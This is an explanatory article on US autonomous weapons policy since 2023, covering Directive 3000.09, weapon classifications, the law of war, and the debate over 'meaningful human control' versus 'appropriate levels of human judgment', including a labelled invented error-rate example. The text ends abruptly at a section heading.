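# Autonomous weapons policy and human oversight of force in US defence AI since 2023

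## Autonomous weapons, the law of war and the debate before 2023

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage (attack) targets without further action by an operator. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades, most of them guns and missiles that shoot down incoming fire. The dispute is over how much a person must decide before a weapon uses force, and who is responsible for the result. In the United States the main rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. Since then the dispute has spread to the AI models that the Pentagon runs on its classified networks. Some of the terms used in the debate predate these models and don't describe them well.

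### Three kinds of weapon

The Pentagon classifies weapons by what the operator decides rather than by how sophisticated the machine is, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes. The classification depends on the meaning of "select". The Department of Defense's original directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), defines selecting a target as determining that a weapon is to attack a single object or a specific group of objects.

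A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets or target groups that an operator has selected. The usual example is a "fire-and-forget" homing missile, which steers itself after the crew picks a target and launches. The Pentagon also includes missiles that lock on after launch, when the crew can no longer choose a target, provided the crew's tactics and procedures make it as likely as possible that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. The classification therefore depends partly on how people use the missile, and two identical missiles could in principle be classified differently.

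The phrase "specific target group" is vague too. The Pentagon's examples are a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a harder case. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones then search for individual tanks in the area, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the commander selected.

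An autonomous weapon system attacks without a person selecting the particular target. The standard example is the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition (a drone with a warhead that circles until it finds a target). It flies to an area its operators have set, searches for radar emissions that match its onboard library, and dives at the source. It can wait for up to nine hours, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary by Gregory Allen for CSIS, a Washington think tank. Allen adds that the manufacturer openly calls the Harpy an autonomous weapon, and that the weapon needs only ordinary software, not machine learning.

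The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) lists only four operational loitering munitions that could find, track and attack targets by themselves, all Israeli. Germany, Britain and the United States had each started similar projects and dropped them. Cost and technical problems contributed, but the US Air Force was also reportedly reluctant to own a weapon it could not control at all times.

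Operator-supervised weapons, called "human-supervised" in the 2012 text, are a subclass of autonomous weapons under the 2023 definition quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). They select and engage targets by themselves, while an operator watches and can stop them before they do unacceptable damage. One example is the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that defends US warships at close range. When its radar detects an object, its computer checks whether the object is approaching, whether its path will hit the ship, and how fast it is moving. The gun fires only at objects heading for the ship within a set range of speeds. A human could not make these checks in the time available.

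SIPRI counted at least 89 countries with automatic air defences. A ban on every weapon that selects and engages targets by itself would therefore, read literally, cover equipment that most of the world's armed forces use and hardly anyone objects to. Most of the debate is about weapons that search for targets, especially people.

### In, on and out of the loop

Outside the Pentagon, people mostly describe human control of weapons in terms of a decision "loop". Human Rights Watch, an advocacy group, set out three terms in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*. With a human "in the loop", the weapon uses force only on a human command. With a human "on the loop", the weapon acts on its own, but an operator supervises it and can override it. With the human "out of the loop", it acts without human input. The Congressional Research Service matches these terms, in order, to semi-autonomous, operator-supervised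 and fully autonomous weapons.

The match is rough because the phrases do not specify which decision the human makes. With the Harpy, a commander decides to launch it and somebody chooses the search area and the list of radars, but nobody chooses the radar it finally hits. People therefore describe the human as out of the loop, although humans made several of the decisions that led to the strike. A pilot who fires a homing missile counts as in the loop but can do nothing after launch. An officer who approves targets that software has found, tracked and ranked is also in the loop, but may know nothing about them beyond what is on the screen.

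Switching modes can also change a machine's category. Many air defence systems have one mode in which an operator must approve each launch and another in which the system fires unless the operator stops it. Marketing adds to the confusion. The American company Anduril advertised its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", but in a 2023 interview cited by Just Security, its chief executive described an operator who makes the final decision on every attack. That would put the operator in the loop and make the drone semi-autonomous because the company chose to, not because of a hardware limit.

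The terms also do not measure how good the human decision is. On 3 July 1988 the warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. According to SIPRI, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly reported that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency. The officers were fully in the loop, but they were under stress and already believed that a fighter was descending to attack them, and they decided to fire.

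### From finding a target to striking it

The steps of an attack show the human's role more clearly than the phrase "in the loop" does. A person or machine has to detect an object, identify it, track it, rank it against other possible targets, select it for attack and then engage it, a sequence soldiers call the kill chain. Machines can do much of this without making a weapon autonomous in the Pentagon's sense. Under the 2012 definitions, a semi-autonomous weapon may acquire, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer itself to impact, as long as a human decides which targets to select.

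A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or actions but does not itself release a weapon. It does the early steps and hands the result to a person or to another system. Such software was already common in 2017. SIPRI found 154 military systems with some automated targeting function:

- In 50 of them the software advised an operator, who kept the decision to engage.
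- Another 49 could engage without an operator's direct involvement.
- For 31 more, mostly air defences, public sources did not settle whether the system could fire by itself.
- The other 24 were almost all unarmed, like the Triton, a US surveillance drone that detects and classifies objects and can mark targets for others to strike.

Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapons. The 2012 text left out unarmed drones. The revision, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also leaves out autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". On a plain reading, software that only recommends targets falls outside the directive, even if the officer using it accepts nearly all of its recommendations. According to Just Security, it is unclear where newer AI agents that draft whole courses of action for a commander would belong.

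### What the law of war requires

The law of war, or international humanitarian law, applies to all of these systems whatever their label. Its most relevant duties here are distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack. Distinction requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants and to attack only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. Precautions in attack require feasible steps to spare civilians, such as verifying the target, choosing a better moment, or calling off the strike if the facts change.

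The targeting software that SIPRI reviewed could make almost none of the judgements that the law of war requires. It checked whether sensor readings matched stored signatures, such as a tank's shape and height or a submarine's sound. This is a crude form of distinction, since the weapon ignores whatever does not match. But robotic sentry guns, the only weapons in the survey that used such software to detect people, could not tell a soldier from a civilian. Only one system, a retired Samsung sentry gun, could recognise raised arms as surrender. None could detect whether civilians were near the target, which both proportionality and precautions depend on. The software also made more errors in bad weather and against cluttered backgrounds.

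Someone must therefore make the legal judgments earlier, when choosing the place, the time and the type of target. In one mode of the British Brimstone missile, for example, the crew gives it an area to search for armoured vehicles, but must first assess whether civilians or friendly forces are there. Air defence crews load the flight paths of civilian aircraft into their systems. The Phalanx can fire at fast boats as well as missiles, while the land-based version engages only projectiles in the air, apparently because a mistaken shot on land is more likely to hurt bystanders.

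A judgment made in advance relies on facts that can go out of date. This matters little during the few seconds of a missile attack over open sea, but it matters a good deal for a munition that circles over a town for hours, because people move. In 2026 Anews, a Turkish news outlet, summarised a similar concern from the International Committee of the Red Cross, that the effects of autonomous weapons are hard to predict and limit, which makes the rules protecting civilians hard to follow.

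Target recognition software has improved since 2017, when its use of machine learning was still confined to research. According to Just Security, Russia deployed the V2U in February 2025, a loitering munition that can reportedly use AI to perceive, select and attack targets without an operator. Better recognition should help with distinction, but it helps less with proportionality, which requires weighing civilian harm against military advantage. Experts disagree about whether that weighing can ever be written as an algorithm.

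States also have a duty to review new weapons before using them, and a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions makes this a treaty obligation for the states that joined it. The United States never ratified the protocol and reviews weapons under its own rules. In 2012, the Department of Defense required weapons that needed high-level approval to undergo a preliminary legal review before formal development and a completed one before fielding. The Deputy Secretary of Defense could waive the other approval requirements in cases of urgent military need, but not the legal review.

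### Where the sides stood at the end of 2022

American policy then rested on the directive of 21 November 2012. Human Rights Watch noted in its *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) that this was the first policy any country had announced on such weapons, and that it came out two days after *Losing Humanity*. The directive required weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, written for a group of academics who favour a ban, Gubrud (2012) said the directive looked at first glance like "a stony rejection" of a ban. The Pentagon never defined "appropriate levels", yet the phrase let officials insist for years that the United States was not building killer robots, as Klare (2023) observes in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*.

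The directive did not prohibit autonomous weapons, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022) corrected news reports that said it did. According to CSIS, two army officers also misstated the policy. In February 2021 a colonel who worked on defences against drones said that policy required a human somewhere in the decision to fire. Two months later the four-star general in charge of Army Futures Command said much the same about lethal force. CSIS pointed out that the words "human in the loop" appear nowhere in Pentagon policy. The directive required senior review, meaning approval by top Pentagon officials, for autonomous weapons outside certain exempt classes.

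By 2022 no part of the department had submitted a weapon for that review. Allen takes this as proof of how demanding the review was, but the lack of submissions is equally consistent with his other finding, since an officer who thinks a weapon is forbidden will not apply to build one. By then the Pentagon had announced an update, and the official in charge of it suggested that major changes were unlikely.

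According to the Congressional Research Service, approximately 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organisations wanted a ban, citing concerns about operational risk, accountability and compliance with the law of war. Many campaigners called for "meaningful human control", a phrase whose meaning is disputed. The United States opposed a ban and argued in a 2018 paper that automated targeting could hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. That may well be true of some weapons, but it does not address accountability, because an accurate weapon can still make a strike that no particular person chose.

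States discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that bans or restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its restrictions are in separate protocols, including those on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and supporters of new rules hoped to add a protocol on autonomous weapons. Informal expert meetings ran from 2014 to 2016, and a formal body, the Group of Governmental Experts, took over in 2017.

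The CCW decides by consensus, so any single state can block a rule against autonomous weapons, including a state that is developing them. Consensus also has an advantage over a majority vote elsewhere, because a treaty adopted that way would not bind the main military powers if they stayed out of it. SIPRI's *Mapping the Innovation Ecosystem Driving the Advance of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2016) reported that several delegations were already worried about how a new protocol would affect innovation. In 2022, after eight years of talks, the states still had no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon.

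## Meaningful human control and human judgment: two standards compared

The states in the CCW found it easier to agree that people must stay responsible for using autonomous weapons than to define those weapons. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), reports that the Group of Governmental Experts affirmed 11 guiding principles in 2019, one of which keeps responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons with humans. The states left open what a person must do to have that responsibility. The United States' standard for this is "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the campaigners' is "meaningful human control". The American standard concerns whether a person has thought properly about the use of force, while the campaigners' standard also concerns whether a person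 can direct and limit what the weapon then does.

### Origins in a British dispute

The term "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons law and helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The group wrote *Killer Robots* (2013) in response to an apparent contradiction in British policy. In March 2013 a defence minister told the House of Lords that weapons would "always be under human control". But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note discussed an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for one type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. According to the note, letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be only a small technical step, and would be entirely legal if the system properly assessed distinction and proportionality.

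Strictly speaking, both statements could be true, since somebody always sets an autonomous weapon's mission. Article 36 replied that setting some of the mission's parameters was not enough, and listed three minimum requirements:

- **Information:** the operator and the planners need to know about the target area, the reason why any specific object came up as a target, the aim of the mission and the weapon's likely effects.
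- **Action:** a person must start the attack by a positive act.
- **Accountability:** the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome.

Article 36 wanted this control over "individual attacks". One attack could include several objects, but control would stop being meaningful if a weapon carried out a series of attacks that each required a new assessment of the target and its surroundings. The group did not reject all weapons that fire on a sensor reading, and it acknowledged that ships' anti-missile guns and some sensor-triggered munitions already did so. It said the case for their legality rested on the operator understanding the sensor and controlling where and for how long it was switched on. It complained that British doctrine gave no guidance on setting those limits.

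Article 36 also raised an objection that better software would not answer. The law of war does not fix the point at which civilian harm becomes excessive, so somebody has to make a moral judgment. The group argues that the law gets its authority from people who could break it and choose not to, and that a machine doesn't choose. This view is contestable, since an anti-missile gun applies limits that people chose beforehand, and hardly anyone thinks this weakens the law. But the view explains why evidence of accuracy often fails to persuade campaigners.

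The phrase became a major theme of the first CCW expert meeting in May 2014, but it lost part of its meaning. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, observed in *Considering How Meaningful Human Control Might Move the Discussion Forward* that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks". Some then meant control over the weapon system, and others meant control over its critical functions (selecting and attacking targets). These are different demands, because a crew that can switch off its anti-missile gun controls the weapon without deciding on each shot.

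### How much the person must know

At the same 2014 meeting, a group of academics, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), proposed a much stricter version. The commander would need full awareness of the target area, the ability to react to any change since planning, enough time to deliberate, and a way to call off the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, written for CNAS, a Washington think tank, objected that hardly any weapon in history would meet this standard. Soldiers who fired a catapult lacked full awareness of where the stone would land and could not call it back. A definition that rules out most of what armies have always done cannot identify what is new about autonomy.

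They therefore started from the ways in which people control weapons now:

- A soldier entering a room may have a fraction of a second to tell a fighter from a civilian.
- A pilot shooting at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers, and another computer steers the missile.
- In a planned air strike, the pilot may have had no part in choosing the target, because lawyers, staff officers and commanders did that earlier.

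Horowitz and Scharre think humans have real control in all of these cases. They contrast them with a case in which a person sits in a room and fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light comes on, without knowing what the target is. Article 36 (2015) likewise told British politicians that control has to be more than pressing a button when a computer gives the instruction.

Horowitz and Scharre drew three conditions for meaningful human control from this comparison. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure they act lawfully. The weapon's design and testing, together with the operators' training, must give them effective control over its use. No one needs complete information, because people in armed forces rely on each other's decisions, but each person is accountable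 for their own part.

These conditions respond to worries about accountability, moral responsibility and weapons that go badly wrong. Horowitz and Scharre cite a real case of the accountability problem, in which American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in the 2003 Iraq war, killing the pilots. People had designed, tested and deployed the system, but it is hard to say who chose those targets.

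It remains unclear whether such conditions add anything to existing law. Horowitz and Scharre describe two schools. One treats meaningful human control as a way to ensure that people can use weapons within the law of war. The other, which they call maximalist, treats it as a separate rule, so that a weapon could satisfy distinction and proportionality and still be illegal. They don't choose between the schools, though a condition about having enough information to act lawfully fits the first one better. *What Is Meaningful Human Control Anyway*, published by the Modern War Institute at the US military academy at West Point, raises the difficulty that the law already requires a commander to gather that information. In April 2015, CNAS told CCW delegates that its points described control over weapons that are not autonomous, and it took no position on whether states should adopt the concept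 (CNAS 2015).

### What the weapon must respond to

A well-informed operator may still use a machine that reacts to the wrong things. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) address this problem using the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. Under this theory, a person controls an action if the process that led to it would have responded to good reasons for acting differently, and if that process was the person's own. Someone acting under a powerful drug fails the first condition, and someone who has been brainwashed fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply both conditions to a whole system of people and machines.

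The "tracking" condition for meaningful human control requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it. Whether a system meets the condition depends on how it would respond if those reasons or facts were different. It would have to register whether children were at the target, and its behaviour would have to change if the commander's reasons changed.

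Passing an ordinary accuracy test doesn't show this. The two philosophers describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake. Somebody then noticed that it relied on snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. No real system responds correctly every time, and they accept that users may need to set "a reasonable threshold" for reliability, though they don't propose one.

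The "tracing" condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly blame them for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give an example in which everyone means well but nobody meets both requirements. The programmers know the weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible. The commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training.

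This account leaves more room for autonomy than the campaign that made the phrase popular. A person can be far from an attack in time and space and still control it, so a future autonomous weapon could in principle meet the standard. The two philosophers thought that the systems of 2018 would not meet it if they started attacks unsupervised in unstructured surroundings. An attack can also meet the standard and still be wrong. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is guilty because he or she is in control of it. The account does not settle whose reasons count when designers, commanders and lawmakers disagree. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, later tried to clear up an ambiguity in the account so that designers could apply it more easily.

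### Limits on the weapon, its surroundings and its operator

Boulanin and colleagues turned the idea into practical measures, partly by working through fictional attacks on land, at sea and in the air with experts in Stockholm in June 2019. An autonomous weapon's surroundings trigger it, so the user does not know exactly what it will hit, where or when. They treat control as whatever reduces that uncertainty or makes up for it. They say the user must have "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects in the place where it will operate, and exercise judgment and intent in the specific attack.

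Some control measures limit the weapon. Users can restrict it to a type of target that civilians don't resemble, confine it to an area, shorten its loiter time (how long it may search), put schools and hospitals on a no-strike list, or set it to shut down if it leaves its limits. Others apply to the surroundings. Navies declare exclusion zones, and armies put up fences and warning signs. The rest concern how people and the machine interact, and include a video link, training, and the power to veto an attack or take over.

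The right mix depends on which measures can work. Nobody can supervise each shot when a ship faces a large number of incoming missiles, so control has to rely more on the weapon's settings and surroundings. An enemy can jam the link to a drone over hostile territory, so supervision can't be the only protection there. A weapon aimed at people is likely to need human supervision in all circumstances, because a soldier can surrender at any moment and a setting chosen an hour earlier won't reflect it. Boulanin and colleagues expect users to need all three kinds of measure in most cases.

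Boulanin and colleagues also say that if a machine proposes targets and a person approves them without real thought, the weapon may in effect be an autonomous one "masquerading" as remote-controlled. The Pentagon's definition of semi-autonomous weapons does not account for this, because it depends on whether an operator selected the target, not on how well the operator did so.

### Whose control it is

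Each of these accounts has to specify which human must exercise control or judgment. In *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the law blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Merel Ekelhof shows why this matters with the example of a routine strike by a crewed aircraft. An F-16 carries satellite-guided bombs to a military compound on a cloudy night with heavy rain. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already approved the target and estimated the risk to civilians. The pilot flies to the release zone, where the bomb's computer suggests the best moment, and presses a switch. The pilot never sees the compound or makes a legal assessment.

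If the test is what the pilot knows and decides, a conventional air strike comes close to the case of a person pressing a button whenever a light bulb comes on. Ekelhof concludes that the test should instead be whether the military organisation controls the critical targeting decisions. Control is spread over the people who set objectives, develop targets, estimate harm, choose weapons and fly the mission. In her view, a treaty that overlooked this could weaken existing law by misdescribing how armed forces make decisions.

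She is surely right that the last press of a button is a poor place to look for control, but that doesn't show that planning can replace all control after launch. In her example, the planners approved the specific compound that the bomb hits. When an autonomous weapon searches for a target, planners have approved only a description, which may match something that nobody looked at. Boulanin and colleagues accept that many people share control but insist that earlier decisions cannot substitute for measures at the point of use.

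The campaigners' side has moved some way towards Ekelhof's position. In an essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, a researcher who helped develop the concept of meaningful human control says that Article 36's version never required physical control of the weapon, and counts military procedures and doctrine as part of human control. The Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* argues that the operator comes in late, and that designers must first make control possible.

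### The American case for judgment

The United States defended its own phrase in working papers for the CCW, including one of August 2018 on human-machine interaction. It argued first that the right amount of human judgment varies with the weapon and the circumstances, so no single minimum could suit them all. Horowitz and Scharre's examples support this. A rule that gave a commander time to deliberate would be sensible for a planned strike but useless against a missile seconds from a ship.

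The second argument was that more manual control can make an attack less accurate. People are slow, get tired and see what they expect to see, as the officers of the Vincennes did. A weapon that steers itself may land closer to its target than one that a person guides. If so, a rule that required more manual control could lead to more civilian deaths.

Both arguments lead to the third, that what matters is whether the weapon carries out the commander's intent. On this view, automation strengthens the human role when it narrows the gap between what the commander wants to hit and what the weapon hits. The argument separates judgment from control. Someone who steers a drone by hand into a building without knowing who is inside has plenty of control but uses very little judgment. A commander who studies a site for a week and then launches a missile that no one can recall has used a good deal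 of judgment but has no control after launch.

The 2012 directive backed the American standard with specific requirements, which Horowitz and Scharre list: safeties in hardware and software, realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, an interface that trained operators understand, clear procedures for switching functions on and off, time limits on operation, protection against tampering and hacking, and training. Most supporters of meaningful human control would want all of these, and Boulanin and colleagues include several among their own measures.

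Because of this overlap, some people think the choice of words matters little. Article 36 wrote in 2014 that "appropriate" and "human judgement" were among several terms for the same or similar ideas, and Ekelhof thinks the disputes are mostly marginal. UNIDIR, however, in a passage that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote, preferred "control" because it considered "judgment" more passive.

The difference does matter for a weapon that searches for targets. A commander's intent may be as general as "destroy the air defence radars in this valley". The more general the intent, the easier it is to claim that the weapon carried it out, even if the weapon attacks things the commander never considered. Accuracy doesn't solve this, since a weapon can accurately hit whatever fits a bad description.

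### One munition under both standards

The following example and its numbers are invented. A commander wants to launch a loitering munition, similar to the Harpy, at enemy radars somewhere in an area of 300 square kilometres. The area also contains non-targets that look like enemy radars to the munition's sensor, such as a weather station or a harbour radar. There are 0.02 of these non-targets per square kilometre, and the munition wrongly attacks 2% of those it encounters.

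If the munition searches the whole area, it meets 300 × 0.02 = 6 non-targets, and the expected number of wrongful attacks is 6 × 0.02 = 0.12 per sortie, or about one in every eight sorties. If the commander cuts the area to 100 square kilometres, the munition meets 2 non-targets and the figure falls to 0.04, or one in 25. A munition with a single warhead can make only one mistake, so the exact chance for the larger area is slightly lower, at 11.4%. The calculation assumes that the munition meets every non-target once and doesn't find a real radar first.

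The three kinds of measure that Boulanin and colleagues propose each change a different number in the calculation:

| Change to the sortie | Non-targets met | Attacked in error | Expected wrongful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 2% | 0.12 |
| Limit on the weapon: search 100 square km | 2 | 2% | 0.04 |
| Limit on the weapon: better recognition | 6 | 0.67% | 0.04 |
| Control of the surroundings: two-thirds of non-targets switched off | 2 | 2% | 0.04 |
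| Supervision: an operator stops two wrongful attacks in three | 6 | 0.67% after vetoes | 0.04 |

The four changes fail in different ways in practice, though they are equally good on paper. If the enemy jams the radio link, a smaller area stays small, but the supervising operator can no longer intervene. The count of non-targets also goes out of date while the munition circles. If the number of non-targets doubles before the search begins, the original 0.12 becomes 0.24.

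Under the American standard, the commander uses judgment before launch by knowing these figures, weighing them against the value of destroying the radars, and comparing the alternatives. Suppose the alternative is a crew that picks targets from a screen and wrongly attacks 4% of the non-targets. The crew would make 0.24 wrongful attacks per sortie, twice as many as the munition alone. On the American argument, the extra human involvement would increase wrongful attacks, so launching the munition could be the better use of judgment. The commander could let it search all 300 square kilometres if the military need justified it.

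Horowitz and Scharre's version of meaningful human control would probably allow the same launch. The commander makes a conscious decision, knows the risks and has a tested weapon, provided that the 2% comes from realistic tests. The remaining question is whether the commander has enough information to make the attack lawful, which depends partly on whether the six non-targets are, for example, unstaffed weather stations or airport radar towers.

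The other accounts are harder to satisfy. Under Article 36's original requirements, the commander performs the positive act and can be held to account, but does not know why the munition would pick any specific object. The six non-targets also have different surroundings, and each arguably needs to be examined separately. Cutting the area to 100 square kilometres helps here in a way the 0.04 figure doesn't reflect, because it leaves only two suspicious objects, few enough for the commander's staff to examine individually and put on a no-strike list.

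A further problem under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition is that a sensor that recognises only radar signals will not respond to a school next to a real enemy radar. The 0.12 excludes such cases because it counts only attacks on the wrong object. Somebody has to rule them out when choosing the area. Tracing requires a person who understands all this and expects to take the blame. If control is spread out as Ekelhof describes, the engineers may know the 2%, the intelligence officers the 0.02 and the planners the 300 square kilometres, without anyone having multiplied them.

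None of the accounts gives a number at which the launch becomes unacceptable. "Appropriate" doesn't settle whether 0.12 is too high, and it is unclear whether one mistake in 25 sorties amounts to "reasonable certainty". The Pentagon leaves such questions to testing, commanders and, for some weapons, senior review. The wording OpenAI used in 2026, "human responsibility for the use of force", would allow any of these figures as long as someone was accountable for the result.

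The two sides would still disagree about a better munition, and more test data won't resolve that. If engineers reduced the expected figure to 0.0001, they would have made most of the American case. A maximalist could accept the figure and still object, because no person chose the object that the munition destroyed.

### The objection that both terms are vague

*Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, a 2019 article by Ekelhof, says of meaningful human control that "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice". Horowitz and Scharre had already warned that an undefined standard could become an "empty platitude" and could appear to settle problems that it did not address. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, support the standard but say that international consensus does not go beyond the principle of human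 responsibility. Article 36 introduced the word "meaningful" after warning that British policy was "so ambiguous as to be meaningless", yet the new term has itself been criticised as ambiguous. The American phrase is also undefined and is open to the same objection.

In *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026) still list meaningful human control among the remedies for autonomous weapons and describe the rules around these weapons as contested and incomplete.

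One reply is that a standard must be loose to cover everything from a ship's gun to a drone over a town. Despite their warning, Horowitz and Scharre wanted a definition flexible enough for the very different ways people already use force. The Stockholm exercise supports this view, since Boulanin and colleagues found no single combination of measures that suited every situation. A limit of 100 square kilometres would be needlessly tight in the middle of an ocean, but on land it could include a whole town. The law of war also uses open terms, and military lawyers apply the word "excessive" to civilian harm even though nobody has put a number on it.

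This is a good answer to the complaint that the standards contain no figures, but a weaker one to UNIDIR's complaint that people do not say what they want humans to control. Two governments could both endorse meaningful human control without changing any weapon, even if one means that an operator can switch the weapon off and the other means that a person examines every target. "Appropriate levels of human judgment" has a similar defect, because the armed force that uses the weapon also decides what is appropriate.

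A standard could specify the questions a commander must answer without dictating the answers. *Taming Killer Robots*, written by Cook for the US Air Force's Air University, recommends judging a weapon's compliance with meaningful human control by time, geography and discernment. A rule of that kind could let the commander set the limits but require them in writing before launch, together with the expected error rate. The rule wouldn't settle whether 0.12 is acceptable in the invented example, but someone would have to calculate the figure and sign it.

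## The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons and its use to 2025

The Pentagon's revised Directive 3000.09, which took effect on 25 January 2023, requires senior officials to sign off on some autonomous weapons, but it does not require anyone to sign off on an expected error rate. Paul Scharre led the group that drafted the 2012 original, and Michael Horowitz directed the Pentagon office that rewrote it. The two also wrote the 2015 CNAS paper on meaningful human control. Horowitz told reporters that the new text made "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", according to Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023). He attributed the timing to a rule that the Pentagon must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years.

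### Design and testing

The directive's central clause requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons "to allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. This wording has not changed since 2012. In *NOTEWORTHY*, a line-by-line commentary, Scharre (2023) notes that a change would have been very significant because the United States had built its position at the UN around the phrase. The Congressional Research Service interprets the phrase to mean that humans must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but it does not require manual control of the weapon.

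Most of the directive's concrete requirements concern testing. They apply to every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, including those that need no senior review and those bought through faster procurement routes. The directive keeps the 2012 requirement to test weapons realistically against an adaptive enemy, and testers must also look for unanticipated behaviour. If the weapon uses AI, they must show that it is robust and that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data. Software changes require further tests to check that the safety features still work.

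The directive requires tests to provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected, that failures will be rare and limited, and that it completes its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. A weapon that can't keep within those limits must break off the attack or ask an operator for further input. Scharre concludes that the Pentagon cannot field a weapon with no limits in time and geography. However, a very large area would still count as a limit.

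The directive's glossary explains that minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", rather than to zero, while still achieving the mission. The directive gives no figure for "acceptable", but makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. An official could therefore set a limit that the invented radar-hunting munition, with its 0.12 expected wrongful attacks per sortie, would have to meet.

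### Senior review, exemptions and waivers

Senior review comes on top of testing and the ordinary purchasing process. Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding:

| Point of review | Officials who must approve |
|---|---|
| Before formal development | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
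| Before fielding | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |

A working group supports the senior officials but does not make the decision. Its members come from offices that include the general counsel, operational testing, AI and the Joint Staff. Horowitz told DefenseScoop that the group would assemble the information the officials needed.

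Four kinds of weapon need no senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with personnel, or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft, against sudden or massed attacks, and that target equipment only
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, and that target equipment only
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of electronic attack, against equipment

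These exemptions depend on how the Pentagon intends to use a weapon, so commanders may not use or modify an exempt weapon for another purpose without approval. The 2023 text also calls for a written record whenever officials decide that a weapon is exempt. Scharre explains that previously no step in the purchasing process made anyone ask whether a weapon needed review.

The exemption for uncrewed vehicles is the loosest. A weapon on a crewed ship is exempt only if it intercepts "time-critical or saturation attacks", but Scharre points out that weapons on uncrewed vehicles don't have to meet this condition. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the exemption depends heavily on the word "defending", since almost any weapon on a drone over enemy territory could be said to defend the drone. He imagined a robot dog that carries supplies and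 has an autonomous cannon to protect itself. If it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fire at them without senior approval, as long as it didn't target humans. Tanks usually have people inside, so the cannon could kill people even if it was only allowed to target equipment.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can still waive senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver does not cover the testing requirements or the central clause on human judgment, which are in other parts of the directive. Its effect on legal review is less clear. The 2012 directive excluded legal review from the waiver, but the 2023 directive drops that exception and lets the waiver cover the whole section containing the reviewers' checklists, which include legal review. A separate paragraph still requires the armed services to conduct legal reviews of all these weapons, so that requirement probably still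 applies after a waiver.

### One munition from prototype to war

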